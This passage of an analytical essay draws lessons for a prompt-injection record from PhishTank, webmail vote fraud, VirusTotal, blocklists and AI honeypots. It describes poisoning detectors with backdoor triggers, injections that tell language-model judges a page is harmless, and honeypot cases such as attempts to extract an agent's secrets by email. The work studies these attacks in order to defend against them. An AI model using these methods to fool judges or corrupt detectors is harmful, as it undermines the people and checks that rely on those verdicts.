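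Duplicates make this even easier. The rock-phish gang sent each recipient a slightly different link to the same site. PhishTank treated every link as a new submission, so 3,260 of the gang's domains produced 120,662 submissions, 60% of the total. Volunteers cast 550,851 votes on them, about 169 per domain. The links had a recognisable format, so an attacker could automate correct votes on them and build a reputation without exposing any site that PhishTank did not already know about. Voters still made mistakes, such as clearing one rock-phish link after identifying five others on the same domain. Injections also come in large numbers of near-copies, so a record that asked for votes on each copy, instead of on the template, would repeat PhishTank's mistake.

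Banning users for errors removes useful contributors. If PhishTank banned users after a fixed number of errors, its most active submitter, with 578 rejected reports, would be among the first banned. A ban based on error rate is fairer to active users, but an attacker can lower that rate by voting on easy cases. It would also remove many honest users. Excluding everyone with more than 5% of their submissions rejected would have removed 1,343 users, or 44% of all submitters, along with 8,433 valid reports.

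Moore and Clayton suggest that PhishTank rely only on its moderators when it suspects an attack. That would probably work, since the moderators cast most of the votes anyway, but it would suspend user voting whenever someone attacks it.

### Weighting votes by what they reveal

The problem with the 97% record is that it measures agreement with a result that was easy to guess. Statistics offers a better measure, which uses two rates for each voter. The true positive rate is the share of real phishing sites that the voter calls phishing. The false positive rate is the share of legitimate sites that the same voter calls phishing. A vote of "phish" then gets the weight

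log(true positive rate / false positive rate).

This follows from Bayes' rule. After a vote, the odds that a site is phishing equal the odds before the vote multiplied by how many times more likely that vote is for a phishing site than for a legitimate one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the weights of independent votes can be added. A vote of "not phish" gets a weight of log((1 − true positive rate) / (1 − false positive rate)), which is normally negative.

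Someone who always votes "phish" has a rate of 100% on both kinds of site. The ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the vote has no weight. The table compares four invented voters, using natural logarithms and assuming that 97% of submissions are phishing.

| Voter | True positive rate | False positive rate | Correct votes | Weight of "phish" | Weight of "not phish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 95% | +2.9 | −2.9 |
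| Suspicious of nearly everything | 99% | 60% | 97% | +0.5 | −3.7 |
| Always votes "phish" | 100% | 100% | 97% | 0 | never used |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The careful voter ranks lower on simple accuracy than the program that always votes "phish". When votes are weighted, the careful voter's "phish" counts about six times as much as the suspicious voter's. The suspicious voter's rare "not phish" counts the most, because this person hardly ever votes "not phish" on a phishing site.

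If PhishTank required odds of 999 to 1 before listing a site, the site would need a score of 6.9. The 97% base rate gives it a starting score of 3.5. Two careful voters or seven suspicious ones would be enough to make up the difference, but programs that always vote "phish" would not, however many of them voted.

To use these weights, the operators have to know each voter's two rates. They can't estimate these rates from ordinary votes, because an attacker may have influenced the verdicts and because legitimate sites are so rare that a voter would have to judge about 1,700 ordinary submissions to see 50. The operators therefore need to add cases whose answers they already know, with a more even mix of phishing and legitimate sites, and voters must not be able to tell these cases from the rest. For injections, the harmless test cases should include difficult ones, such as security articles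 that quote an attack.

Even a voter who labels 50 out of 50 harmless seeds correctly could have a false positive rate of up to about 6%, so the operators should limit how much weight any voter can earn. New voters should start with none. Most PhishTank users voted only a few times, so most of them would never earn any weight, and a small group of regulars would again hold all of it, though a test would have chosen them.

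The method also has weaknesses that better estimates would not fix. An attacker can answer every seed honestly and lie about only one site. Suppose two careful voters say that site is phishing, and three of the attacker's accounts, each with the same weight as a careful voter, say it isn't. The score falls to about 0.5, or odds of less than two to one, and the site stays off the list. Earning that weight used to take a lot of human work, but a language model could now do much of it cheaply.

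Adding up the weights also assumes that voters err independently, which isn't true of three accounts run by one person or of honest people who fall for the same trick. Probably no weighting would have corrected the twelve unanimous errors. Finally, seeds need a correct answer, and reviewers may never agree on one for cases such as a site owner's trap for scrapers.

An alternative is to decide in advance whom to trust. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), the industry body behind the feed that Lee and colleagues used, accredits organisations to report directly to its blocklist. According to APWG's *Accredited Reporter Intro and Application*, each report carries a confidence factor that reflects the reporter's expertise and authority, and reporters can give a phishing email a factor of 100 if a person has checked it. This is much faster than a vote and hard for a stranger to manipulate,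 but it shuts out ordinary users, and an organisation's standing is a weaker guide to its accuracy than a test would be.

### False votes in webmail

Moore and Clayton described attacks that could happen, and spammers have carried them out in webmail. When users mark a message as "not spam", the provider takes this as evidence that similar messages, or others from the same server, are legitimate. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) describes spammers who used large numbers of hijacked webmail accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. The spammers' servers could then keep sending for longer before the filter blocked them.

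The researchers studied four months of votes from a large webmail provider. Their method, which groups accounts by behaviour, identified 1.1 million accounts as potentially compromised. They report a low false positive rate of 0.17%, but if it applies to all honest accounts, a provider with 100 million of them would wrongly flag 170,000.

Hijacked accounts are harder to deal with than newly registered ones. They belong to real people and may have years of normal activity, so a provider can't exclude them by requiring a valid email address or a minimum account age. It has to look for accounts that act together.

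Spammers could also cite the false votes to defend their mail. In 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen for sending spam to Hotmail users and manipulating the filter. Virus Bulletin (2010) reports that the "not spam" votes came from phony accounts. An associate of Mizhen's argued that the messages couldn't be spam, since many users had moved them out of their junk folders.

Elie Bursztein, who led Google's research on online abuse, wrote in 2018 that spammers had made at least four large attempts to mislead Gmail's filter between late 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. An injection record would be a smaller target than Gmail, but it would also have far fewer honest votes to offset the false ones.

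### Detectors that learn from reports

A false label affects only one entry in a list, but if a company trains a detector on that list, the label can also change how the detector judges texts that nobody has reported. An attacker might try to make the detector more lenient in general, as the Gmail spammers did, or plant a backdoor that makes it call any text containing a particular phrase harmless but otherwise work normally. The backdoor is harder to notice because ordinary accuracy tests don't contain the phrase.

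An attacker can also exploit honest labels by filling obvious spam with words from a company's genuine emails. When users correctly report the messages, the filter becomes more likely to mark the company's real mail as spam. Someone could do the same to an injection detector by surrounding a crude injection with text copied from a competitor's website.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, gives reason to doubt that a large enough collection of honest reports would dilute any poison. The researchers trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. About 250 such documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean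 text as the smallest.

The number of false reports needed to corrupt an injection detector may be higher or lower than 250, because the models in the study learned to continue text, whereas a detector learns to classify it. An attacker would also have to get the false labels past whoever checks them. Merging copies of the same template would remove the simplest attempts, but not those that vary the wording around the trigger. Still, the study suggests that a record shouldn't rely on its size for protection. If the record stores who submitted and labelled each entry, a company that discovers a dishonest contributor can remove every entry they submitted or labelled and retrain its detector.

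### PhishTank today

Cisco's security research group, Talos, now runs PhishTank, which is still active. Its front page invites visitors to register and lists new submissions. A page titled *PhishTank* on the phishing tracker phishunt.io shows addresses from the service dated as recently as 20 November 2026.

In practice, however, registration seems to have been closed for a long time. Between PhishTank's *Stats* and a later copy of the site's figures, both undated, members submitted 245,505 more addresses, but their number rose by only four, from 184,664 to 184,668. Cisco's FAQ does not mention a closure, but says that Talos plans to rewrite the whole system and gives no date.

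The closure also affects people who have never wanted to vote. *Does Cisco own PhishTank?*, a post by RussellDymond on Cisco's community forum, describes an Australian training college whose website was hacked in March 2023. RussellDymond, who looked after the website, restored it the same day, but PhishTank still listed it about ten months later. PhishTank's FAQ tells owners to report such errors through a link on its site, but RussellDymond could not do this without an account. RussellDymond also says that four requests to Talos went unanswered. A record that labels other people's websites needs a way to appeal that doesn't require an account.

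Members cast 533,408 votes in the time between the two copies of the totals, and 96% came from four accounts, named darkmoon, Dev, Shazza and June. Each added between 128,251 and 128,280 votes. Four volunteers working independently are unlikely to end up within 30 votes of each other, so one operator or program probably controls all four accounts. Cisco may well be using them to keep the list going, since the number of confirmed phishing sites rose by 118,915 over the same period. But a Sybil attack would look the same in the public figures, and outsiders can't tell from PhishTank's pages which it is.

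## VirusTotal, where many detectors label the same file

VirusTotal runs suspicious files through dozens of malware detectors. Each detector comes from a known security company, so fake voters are less of a problem than on PhishTank, where the four busiest accounts look like separate people but probably aren't. However, the security companies license, buy and sometimes copy one another's work, so it is still hard to know how many of the verdicts on a file are independent. A record of injections would face the same difficulty if it used several language models as judges.

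### From an upload to 70 labels

People can send VirusTotal a file, a web address, a domain, an IP address or a file's hash, as Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal tips, tricks and myths* (2018) explains. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents and used to identify the file. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal checks whether it already has a file with that hash and, if not, forwards the file to 71 outside companies, whose detectors, or engines, each return a label. VirusTotal stores the labels so that other users can look them up later. It also shares data on suspicious files with security companies.

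The user then has to turn about 70 labels into one verdict. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained their method, 82 set a threshold, counting a file as malicious if at least a certain number of engines flagged it. Fifty of them required only one engine, while two required 40. Ten papers relied on engines their researchers considered reputable, but they didn't agree on which ones. Of all 115 papers, 104 used labels from a single day.

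### Labels that change from day to day

To find out how much a file's labels depend on the day it is scanned, Zhu and colleagues took 14,423 Windows programs that were new to VirusTotal on 31 August 2018, had it rescan them every day for 13 months, and tracked the labels from 65 engines. They chose the files so that about half were flagged by at least one engine on the first day and the rest by none.

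The engines changed their labels 2.57 million times. These changes amounted to less than 1% of all the labels collected, but they affected 91% of the files. About two thirds of them were part of brief glitches, in which an engine switched its label and switched back the next day. In 67% of cases, the engine had received an update between the two scans. In another 15%, the same version of an engine with the same update date gave two different labels, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

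Waiting didn't help much. After 50 days, only 9.37% of the files had no further changes to come, the same share that had no changes at any point.

The choice of threshold mattered much more. The table gives the share of files that would have counted as malicious on some days and harmless on others.

| Rule for calling a file malicious | Files with a changing verdict |
|---|---|
| At least 1 of 65 engines | 41.6% |
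| At least 2 | 3.1% |
| At least 40 | 30.2% |
| At least 50 | 45.0% |
| At least 1 of 9 "reputable" engines | 1.8% |

A verdict changes only when the number of engines flagging the file crosses the threshold. Most files in this sample had either very few flags or many, so their flag counts rarely crossed a threshold in between. A threshold of one was the most popular choice in the survey, even though it lets a single engine's glitch change the verdict. Any threshold from 2 to 31 kept the share of changing verdicts below 10%.

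However, a good threshold doesn't stay good. *Maat* (2020) found that requiring three or four engines gave more accurate labels for recent Android apps than requiring one engine or half of them, but the accuracy of such rules shifted within four months. One reason, according to *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020), is that VirusTotal regularly adds and removes engines, including some that label the apps correctly. VirusTotal also doesn't rescan old files unless a user asks, so the label it shows today may be years old.

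The exact rates come from one set of Windows files and from engines that have since changed. *Re-measuring the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines from Millions of Samples* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers far more files and is a useful second source for anyone who needs a rate for planning.

Language models change at least as often as antivirus engines, and they can give different answers to the same question. An injection record should therefore store every judge's label with the model's version and the date, instead of only the final verdict, so that others could apply a different threshold later. Running each judge several times would catch some of the glitches, much as Zhu and colleagues recommend scanning a file on three consecutive days.

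### Stable verdicts can still be wrong

Zhu and colleagues also wanted to know how often the engines were right, so they needed files that they knew to be malicious or harmless but that the engines had never seen. They took four known pieces of ransomware (programs that encrypt a victim's files and demand payment) and made 120 new versions with two obfuscation tools, which scramble a program's code without changing what it does. They used the same tools to make 80 versions of two harmless programs, a sorting program and a text editor. Legitimate companies also obfuscate software, for instance to protect it from copying.

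About three quarters of the engines flagged at least some of the obfuscated harmless files, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. These engines seem to have treated obfuscation itself as a sign of malware. Several well-known products, including Microsoft's and Symantec's, raised many false alarms.

For ordinary harmless programs, any threshold between 2 and 15 engines worked well. For scrambled ones, the threshold had to be roughly 45 to 55 engines before at least 95% of the flagged files were malicious, and at that level only about half of the ransomware was caught. The exact numbers may not apply elsewhere, since all 200 scrambled files came from six programs. But injection detectors that react to typical attack phrases also flag harmless security articles, and adding more detectors of the same kind won't help.

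### Engines that move together

If 20 engines flag a file, it matters whether 20 companies examined it or one company did and the other 19 followed. Zhu and colleagues grouped engines by how similar their labels were over time and found five tight groups, containing 16 engines in total. The largest had six, including BitDefender, GData and ESET. Any two of these six gave nearly identical labels over the whole period on about 98% of files.

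This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because two accurate engines would agree on most files even if they never exchanged information. The timing of label changes is better evidence. In one example, five engines from this group changed their labels on the same days.

In *ClarAVy*, Joyce, Everett and colleagues (2025) list ordinary business reasons for such agreement: some companies license their engine to others, some products have the same owner, and some products copy other products' results. They add that there seem to be other, poorly understood causes. Zhu and colleagues caution that an engine that regularly follows another may not be copying it, since both could be reacting to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

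ClarAVy is a tool that identifies which family a malicious file belongs to, counting matching answers from related products as a single vote. It builds on the Dawid–Skene algorithm, which compares the votes to estimate how often each voter confuses one answer with another, without needing the correct answers. Joyce and colleagues report that ClarAVy was 8 and 12 percentage points more accurate than the previous leading tool on two collections of malware. But if most voters make the same mistake, a method that learns from their votes will tend to repeat it. *AndroTruth* (2025), which compares automatic labels with experts' written analyses of Android malware, uses the term "misleading consensus" for cases where two or more tools agree on a family but the experts disagree with them. An injection record would therefore still need some cases that people have checked independently.

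### Identical pages, identical gaps

An experiment with phishing pages gives clearer evidence of shared labels. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Opening the Blackbox of VirusTotal*, put 36 fake login pages online under random addresses, half imitating PayPal's page and half imitating that of the IRS, the US tax authority. Twice a week they submitted the addresses to VirusTotal, which passed them on to 68 companies.

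Only 15 of the 68 detectors flagged any of the pages within two weeks. At least ten flagged the PayPal pages in the first week, but none flagged an IRS page until the researchers had also sent the pages directly to individual companies. Even a rule that treats a page as malicious when a single detector flags it would have missed every IRS page that week. When every detector labels a page harmless, it may only be because none has been trained on that kind of attack.

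The three best companies, Netcraft, Emsisoft and Fortinet, each found the same 26 pages. All the PayPal pages had the same content, as did all the IRS pages, so there was no obvious reason to catch one and miss another. If each company had missed four PayPal pages and six IRS pages at random, the chance of two companies missing the same ten would be about one in 57 million. The misses may not have been random, because the researchers sent each page to a different company in the second week and some companies may pass on more information than others. But that would also mean the three had shared information. Peng and colleagues suspect that some companies copy or synchronise their lists, but say that confirming it would take a more rigorous experiment.

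The labels were also slow to update. VirusTotal showed the results of a first scan only after someone requested a second. Most of the "malicious" labels stayed after the researchers replaced the phishing pages with blank ones. One of the 68 sources is PhishTank, where people vote, so a wrong vote there could reappear on VirusTotal as another company's label.

### The harmless files that Kaspersky marked as malicious

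The Russian antivirus company Kaspersky directly tested whether other companies copied its detections. According to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's own research site, Securelist, the idea came from a German computer magazine, which created a clean file, asked Kaspersky to add a false detection for it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners flagged it. Kaspersky then created 20 clean files, added false detections for ten, and repeatedly uploaded all 20. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging the ten files with false detections.

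The article gives no result for the other ten files, which should have shown how many of these labels would have appeared anyway. It acknowledges that some of the false detections probably came from overcautious software instead of copying. Boris Sharov, chief executive of the Russian competitor Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar experience. He said that Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and half of all products did a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them itself.

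Securelist attributes the copying to the way magazines tested antivirus products. Testers couldn't examine hundreds of thousands of files by hand, so they treated many files as malicious because other products flagged them. A company that correctly let a clean file through would then lose points, so copying other products' detections was safer. The same could happen with injections if customers rate filters by how many of a record's entries they block, because filter makers would then have a reason to block entries wrongly listed as injections.

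In August 2015 Reuters published a much more serious allegation by anonymous former Kaspersky employees, that the company had tricked its rivals into blocking legitimate files. According to Schneier on Security's *Did Kaspersky Fake Malware?*, engineers allegedly inserted malicious code into important software found on many PCs and sent the altered file to VirusTotal anonymously. Competitors' products would flag the altered file and, if the original was similar enough, might flag that too and delete it from customers' computers.

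Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It said its only experiment was the public one with 20 useless files, and that it was itself a victim in 2012, when someone uploaded bad files to VirusTotal and caused a series of false detections. Leading antivirus companies met privately in October 2013 to discuss these incidents, but according to the statement it remained unclear who was responsible. IT Pro's *Kaspersky allegations*, an opinion piece, finds no proof either way.

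The technique matters for a record regardless of who used it. The label on the altered file is correct, so checking labels more carefully wouldn't stop the attack. The error comes later, when a detector treats the legitimate part of the file as evidence of malware. Someone could do the same to a record of injections by adding a hostile line to a standard privacy notice that thousands of websites use, then reporting it truthfully. Each entry should therefore mark which words are the attack.

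### A checker that attackers can use

Attackers can also use VirusTotal as an oracle, security researchers' term for a system that an attacker can query repeatedly and learn from. Before releasing a malicious file, its author can upload modified versions until few engines flag it. Malware writers have used VirusTotal this way, and researchers have identified some of them through the user IDs attached to uploads.

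Small changes to a malicious page can sharply reduce how many companies flag it. On average, about 12 companies flagged Peng and colleagues' undisguised fake PayPal pages. When they used a screenshot of the real page as the background, the average fell to 4.5, and when they scrambled the page's code, it fell to two. They tried each method on only two pages. An attacker could run the same test for free.

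Attackers can also use VirusTotal during an attack to check whether anyone has become suspicious. Suppose an attacker makes a unique file for one victim and looks up its hash every day. While VirusTotal has no record of the file, probably nobody has submitted it. Once a result appears, the attacker knows that someone is suspicious and can switch to another file. The attacker never has to reveal the file, because the lookup needs only the hash.

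VirusTotal limits the number of automated requests and, at least in 2020, didn't give researchers access to the history of scans. It also offers paying customers private scans, which don't share the file with others. Each measure makes defenders' work harder. *RawMal-TF* (2025) describes a research team that planned to label a large malware collection with VirusTotal but gave up because of the limits on free access. And if a company scans a suspicious file privately, nobody else gets a warning.

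Limits don't stop a determined attacker either. Zhu and colleagues installed 36 of the antivirus products on their own virtual machines and took the machines offline so that the products couldn't report the files to their makers. An attacker can do the same. The installed version of a product disagreed with its VirusTotal version on a quarter or more of the ransomware files on average, but the installed version is the one that protects real customers.

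For injections, hiding the judges would probably achieve even less, because anyone can pay to use many of the same language models and test wordings on them. Attackers can't learn from those tests whether anyone has noticed an injection that is already online. A record could temporarily withhold that information by delaying exact-text searches of new reports, though this would also delay honest users checking a suspicious page. The delay would matter mostly for theft, since protesters and pranksters have little reason to hide.

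### Language models as judges

ClawHub, a public registry of skills (add-ons) for the agent software OpenClaw, already combines VirusTotal with a language model. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills that had been through three scanners. VirusTotal looked for known malware, and a second scanner looked for suspicious patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, partly relies on a language model and looks for risks in a skill's instructions and permissions. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, then received the three results and other information and gave the final verdict. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA or for the foundation behind OpenClaw.

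The scanners agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. VirusTotal flagged 5,225 skills and the pattern scanner flagged 4,434. They had 586 in common, compared with about 340 if both had picked skills at random. On Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no pair of scanners scored above 0.082. Of the skills that any scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one.

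Much of this disagreement is harmless because the scanners look for different things. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, often for permissions that are risky but necessary. For example, one skill with the maximum risk score copies the user's meeting notes to local files, as it openly says it will. Counting how many scanners flag a skill works only if they are all looking for the same thing. A threshold of two scanners would make little sense here, since it would discard most of the malware that only VirusTotal recognises.

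Agreement between SkillSpector and the final verdict is harder to interpret. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills that the final model called suspicious, but only 7% of the 206 that it called malicious. The first figure is not independent confirmation, because the final model had seen SkillSpector's results. Both also rely on language models, so they may share the same biases. Koc and colleagues acknowledge this possible overlap in biases and treat the verdicts as provisional labels. The final model reported high confidence in 87% of its verdicts, but without human labels nobody can tell whether that confidence is justified.

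An injection record could hide each judge's answer from the others, but shared training would be hard to avoid. Language models learn from much of the same public text, and sometimes from each other's output, so they will probably be fooled by some of the same pages.

Suppose each of five judges catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 10% of harmless pages. If their errors are independent, all five will flag 59% of injections but only one harmless page in 100,000, so a unanimous vote multiplies the odds that a page contains an injection by about 59,000. Now suppose half of each judge's false alarms come from pages that all five wrongly flag, such as articles quoting an attack. Each judge is as accurate as before, but all five now flag about 5% of harmless pages, and a unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only about 12, compared with nine for a single judge.

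In the largest scan of the web, reviewers confirmed roughly a third of the candidates outside HTTP headers. If a third of the reports to a record were real injections, about one in seven unanimous verdicts in the second case would be wrong. Requiring more judges of the same kind to agree wouldn't help, because pages they all mislabel would still get a unanimous vote, while real injections would get one less often. The record's operators would have to measure the judges' shared errors on pages with known labels, and people would need to check a sample of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones.

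Antivirus engines usually don't follow instructions in the files they examine, but a language model may. An injection can state that the page is safe, as the scam advertisement that Unit 42 reported did. If the same wording works on several models, they all return the same false verdict, so shared errors are most likely when someone is trying to cause them. Operators can limit the damage by giving the models no tools and accepting only a fixed set of answers, but one of those answers has to be "harmless", and an injection can still produce it. A better check is to include a detector that doesn't follow instructions, such as a search for hidden text. When that detector finds a command to an AI on a page that every language model calls harmless, a person should read the page.

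## DShield and shared blocklists, where each source sees part of the attacks

Even good judges can only label what someone sends them. DShield, a project of the security training organisation SANS, collects reports from volunteers about the attacks that reach their own networks. Studies of DShield and similar sources show roughly how much such reports miss, even when many people contribute.

### How DShield works

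A firewall blocks unwanted connections and keeps a log of them. Each line gives the time, the sender's address, and the address and port the sender tried to reach, where a port is a number that identifies the service a connection is for. Volunteers' computers send these logs to DShield automatically. DShield combines them and publishes daily totals, such as the number of blocked attempts on each port and the number of sources and targets. One blocked attempt means little to the firewall's owner, but a sudden rise on the same port across hundreds of networks can be the first sign of a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself.

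In *Mapping Internet Sensors With Probe Response Attacks*, Bethencourt, Franklin and Vernon (2005) put the number of DShield contributors at about 2,000, from individuals to universities and companies. Together, these contributors monitored 687,340 addresses. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *DShield Sensor*, most contributors now run the project's honeypot instead of sending firewall logs. A honeypot is a decoy system with no real users, so any contact with it is suspicious.

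According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *How to contribute your data to DShield / ISC*, DShield asks owners of large networks to send data from only a few addresses. It wants many different contributors instead of a few big ones, and often finds home connections the most interesting. PhishTank, by contrast, relied on two organisations for most of its submissions. If one large company supplied most of the reports to an injection record, the record would mainly describe attacks on that company's customers.

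### How little the feeds overlap

Many companies and volunteer groups publish feeds, which are regularly updated lists of internet addresses or files they consider malicious. Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Reading the Tea Leaves*, collected 47 feeds of addresses and eight of malware hashes between December 2017 and July 2018. They grouped the address feeds by six kinds of attack, to compare only feeds meant to list the same thing.

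Most addresses still appeared in only one feed. This was true of 73% of the addresses listed for scanning (probing many computers for weaknesses), 88% of those listed for guessing passwords, and more than 97% in the other four categories. Of the nine scanning feeds, DShield had the smallest share of addresses that appeared in none of the others, at 31% of its 361,004. This makes sense because someone who scans the whole internet will reach many people's sensors. Data from 2016 showed much the same pattern.

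Low overlap between feeds can mean that they miss a lot or that they contain many errors, since two feeds are unlikely to make the same mistake independently. Li and colleagues therefore compared the scanning feeds with a network telescope, a block of about 16 million mostly unused addresses where nearly all incoming traffic is unsolicited. In three months, the telescope recorded scans from 20.7 million addresses. The scanning feeds together listed 425,286 addresses in that time and covered less than 2% of the telescope's total. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds covered only about 10%. The telescope had also recorded 85% of the addresses in the feeds, so the feeds were mostly right about what they listed but left out most of the scanners.

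Nothing like the telescope exists for injections, because an injection does nothing until an agent opens the page or email that contains it.

Even paid sources seem to see only part of the attacks. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two of the leading commercial providers, in a market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Licences forbid customers to share this data, so one of the researchers worked as an intern at a company that subscribed to both. For 22 hacking groups that both providers claimed to track, the two had on average only 2.5% of file hashes, 2.8% of internet addresses and 4.0% of domain names in common. When both listed something, one was on average more than a month behind the other. Four large free feeds contained less than 1% of what the paid providers listed.

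Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid data, and few worried about coverage. They preferred small, carefully selected feeds that took up less of their analysts' time. The operators of an injection record may therefore get many complaints about false alarms and hardly any about missing attacks, so they would have to measure coverage themselves.

A new source can contain attacks that the established lists lack. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Phishing Reports on Twitter*, Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh collected 16,486 tweets that reported phishing sites in the summer of 2021. They found many of them by searching for "hxxp", which people write in place of "http" so that nobody opens a dangerous link by accident, a practice called defanging. The tweets contained 11,139 different addresses, which overlapped very little with those in PhishTank or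 OpenPhish, another free feed. Of these addresses, 87% were real phishing sites, and about 31% were still online a week after the report. However, one account posted 48% of the tweets, so this source depended on a single person or program even more than PhishTank did.

### Estimating what nobody reported

The overlap between two lists can also help to estimate how much is missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For two lists with n1 and n2 entries, of which m appear on both, the estimated total is

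N = n1 × n2 / m.

When Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank's list with a private company's, they also counted the sites that appeared on both. After they removed duplicates from four weeks of data, PhishTank had 8,296 ordinary phishing sites and the company had 8,730, with 5,711 on both lists. PhishTank had therefore found 65% of the company's sites. If it had also found 65% of all phishing sites, the total would be 8,296 × 8,730 / 5,711, or about 12,700. The two lists together contain 11,315 sites, so both would have missed about 1,400.

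This calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other, but that assumption didn't hold here. A single PhishTank user, PhishReporter, had sent in 63% of the submissions that matched the company's list. Moore and Clayton understood this user to be an organisation that collates phishing reports, and concluded that it supplied the company too. Sites that both lists receive from the same supplier increase m without making either list more complete. Because the calculation divides by m, the estimate comes out too low.

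As a rough correction, suppose 63% of the shared sites, or about 3,600, reached both lists through PhishReporter. Without them, PhishTank has about 4,700 sites and the company has 5,130, with 2,110 in common, which gives an estimated total of 11,400. Adding the 3,600 back brings the total to 15,000, and the number of sites missing from both lists rises from 1,400 to about 3,700. The true number could be higher still, because some of the other matches may also have come from shared suppliers. Some phishing sites are also easier to find than others, for instance because the criminals sent the link to millions of people. Both lists tend to contain those sites, which also makes the estimate too low.

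The estimate can also be too high. Bouwman and colleagues found 44 indicators that both paid providers listed over five months, which was 13% of one provider's list and 1.3% of the other's. The lists therefore had roughly 340 and 3,400 entries, and the formula gives a total of about 26,000, seven times as many as the two lists combined. But the providers get much of their data from their own customers' networks. If they have different customers, and attackers use different addresses for different victims, the overlap would be tiny even if each provider saw nearly every attack on its own customers.

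To make such an estimate for injections, two sources would need to count the same thing. Many injections are copies of one template, so a list of pages can't be compared with a list of wordings. Both sources would need to keep the exact text, its location and the date they first saw it, so that researchers could match entries. They would also need to record where each report originally came from, so that researchers could set aside entries from a shared supplier. Moore and Clayton could only partly reconstruct those origins. Both sources would also have to describe where they looked, because a scan of public websites and a company's email filter might have no injections in common, and the formula would then give no answer.

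The overlap also has to be fairly large. If two sources with 100 injections each have two in common, the estimate is 5,000, and one more match would lower it to about 3,300. The published lists don't yet allow even an estimate this rough. Unit 42's and Sewani's lists have one page in common, but Unit 42 gives no total.

### Decoys that could collect injections

A second source would be most useful if it covered places that web scans miss, such as email and pages that show an injection only to agents. Decoys could cover them, but most existing AI honeypots collect other data.

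*InferD* (Hammouchi and Lenzini, 2026) describes a honeypot that imitates servers for running AI models and connecting agents to tools. It sends replies written in advance and never runs a model or anything that a visitor submits. In eight weeks it received 24,192 requests from 2,342 addresses, and 71% of the addresses made only one request. The most interesting requests were 601 from three addresses, which carried a program designed to steal passwords and access keys from the server. This attack targeted ordinary server software and did not depend on persuading a model. Hammouchi and Lenzini report little real traffic from agents, and they do not generalize from their single machine to the wider internet.

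The security company GreyNoise set up three decoys for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. One was open to anyone, one required an access key, and one imitated a developer's system with a key left exposed, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). GreyNoise found no evidence of attacks aimed at MCP software. But its decoy AI servers recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026, according to ThaiCERT's *Over 91,000 AI Attack Attempts Detected, Targeting Ollama and OpenAI-Related Systems* (2026). Some of these visitors may have been researchers. Zenity Labs' *Threat actors are already scanning for your AI deployments and middleware* focuses on one of two campaigns, partly because the company thought that one was more likely to be the work of real attackers.

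All of these decoys rely on an attacker connecting to them, but an indirect injection takes effect when an agent reads it. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) distinguishes such passive honeypots from active ones, which pose as a victim and visit suspicious pages themselves. A decoy for injections would have to be active, browsing websites and receiving email as an agent does, and saving everything it was sent. It could probably work without a language model, as InferD does, but an attacker who expected a sensible reply before sending the real injection would soon notice.

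Two small experiments came closer to this. In February 2026, a researcher at the security company Tenable posed as an agent on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook* describes the first three replies. One was a request to run an installation command to join a church, another was a request to share the agent's cryptocurrency wallet, and the third was an instruction to run a command to look at a marketplace for bots. These were real attempts by people who didn't know that anyone was studying them, although three replies are far too few to show how common such attempts are.

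The other experiment used a real agent with an email inbox. fernandoi's *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* describes how the agent's owner publicly invited people to trick it into revealing a file of secrets. Willison (2026) reports that none of about 6,000 attempts succeeded, but warns that a more sophisticated attacker might still get through. Google suspended the email account for three days, the model cost $200 to run, and after a few hundred attacks the agent began skipping emails that looked like more attacks. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes. Because everyone knew it was a challenge, the emails are better evidence of how people play such games than of what criminals send.

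A company could also put the decoy inside its real agent. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes software that adds fake tools with tempting names, such as an administrator's command line, and treats any call to one as proof of an injection. The paper claims 100% precision because no harmless request would lead to these tools. That seems too confident, since a model might call one by mistake during an ordinary task. The method also catches only injections that the agent obeys and that ask for something the fake tools appear to offer. It would miss an instruction to make a payment with the agent's real payment tool. Still, the attacks it recorded would be real ones, because the agent serves real users.

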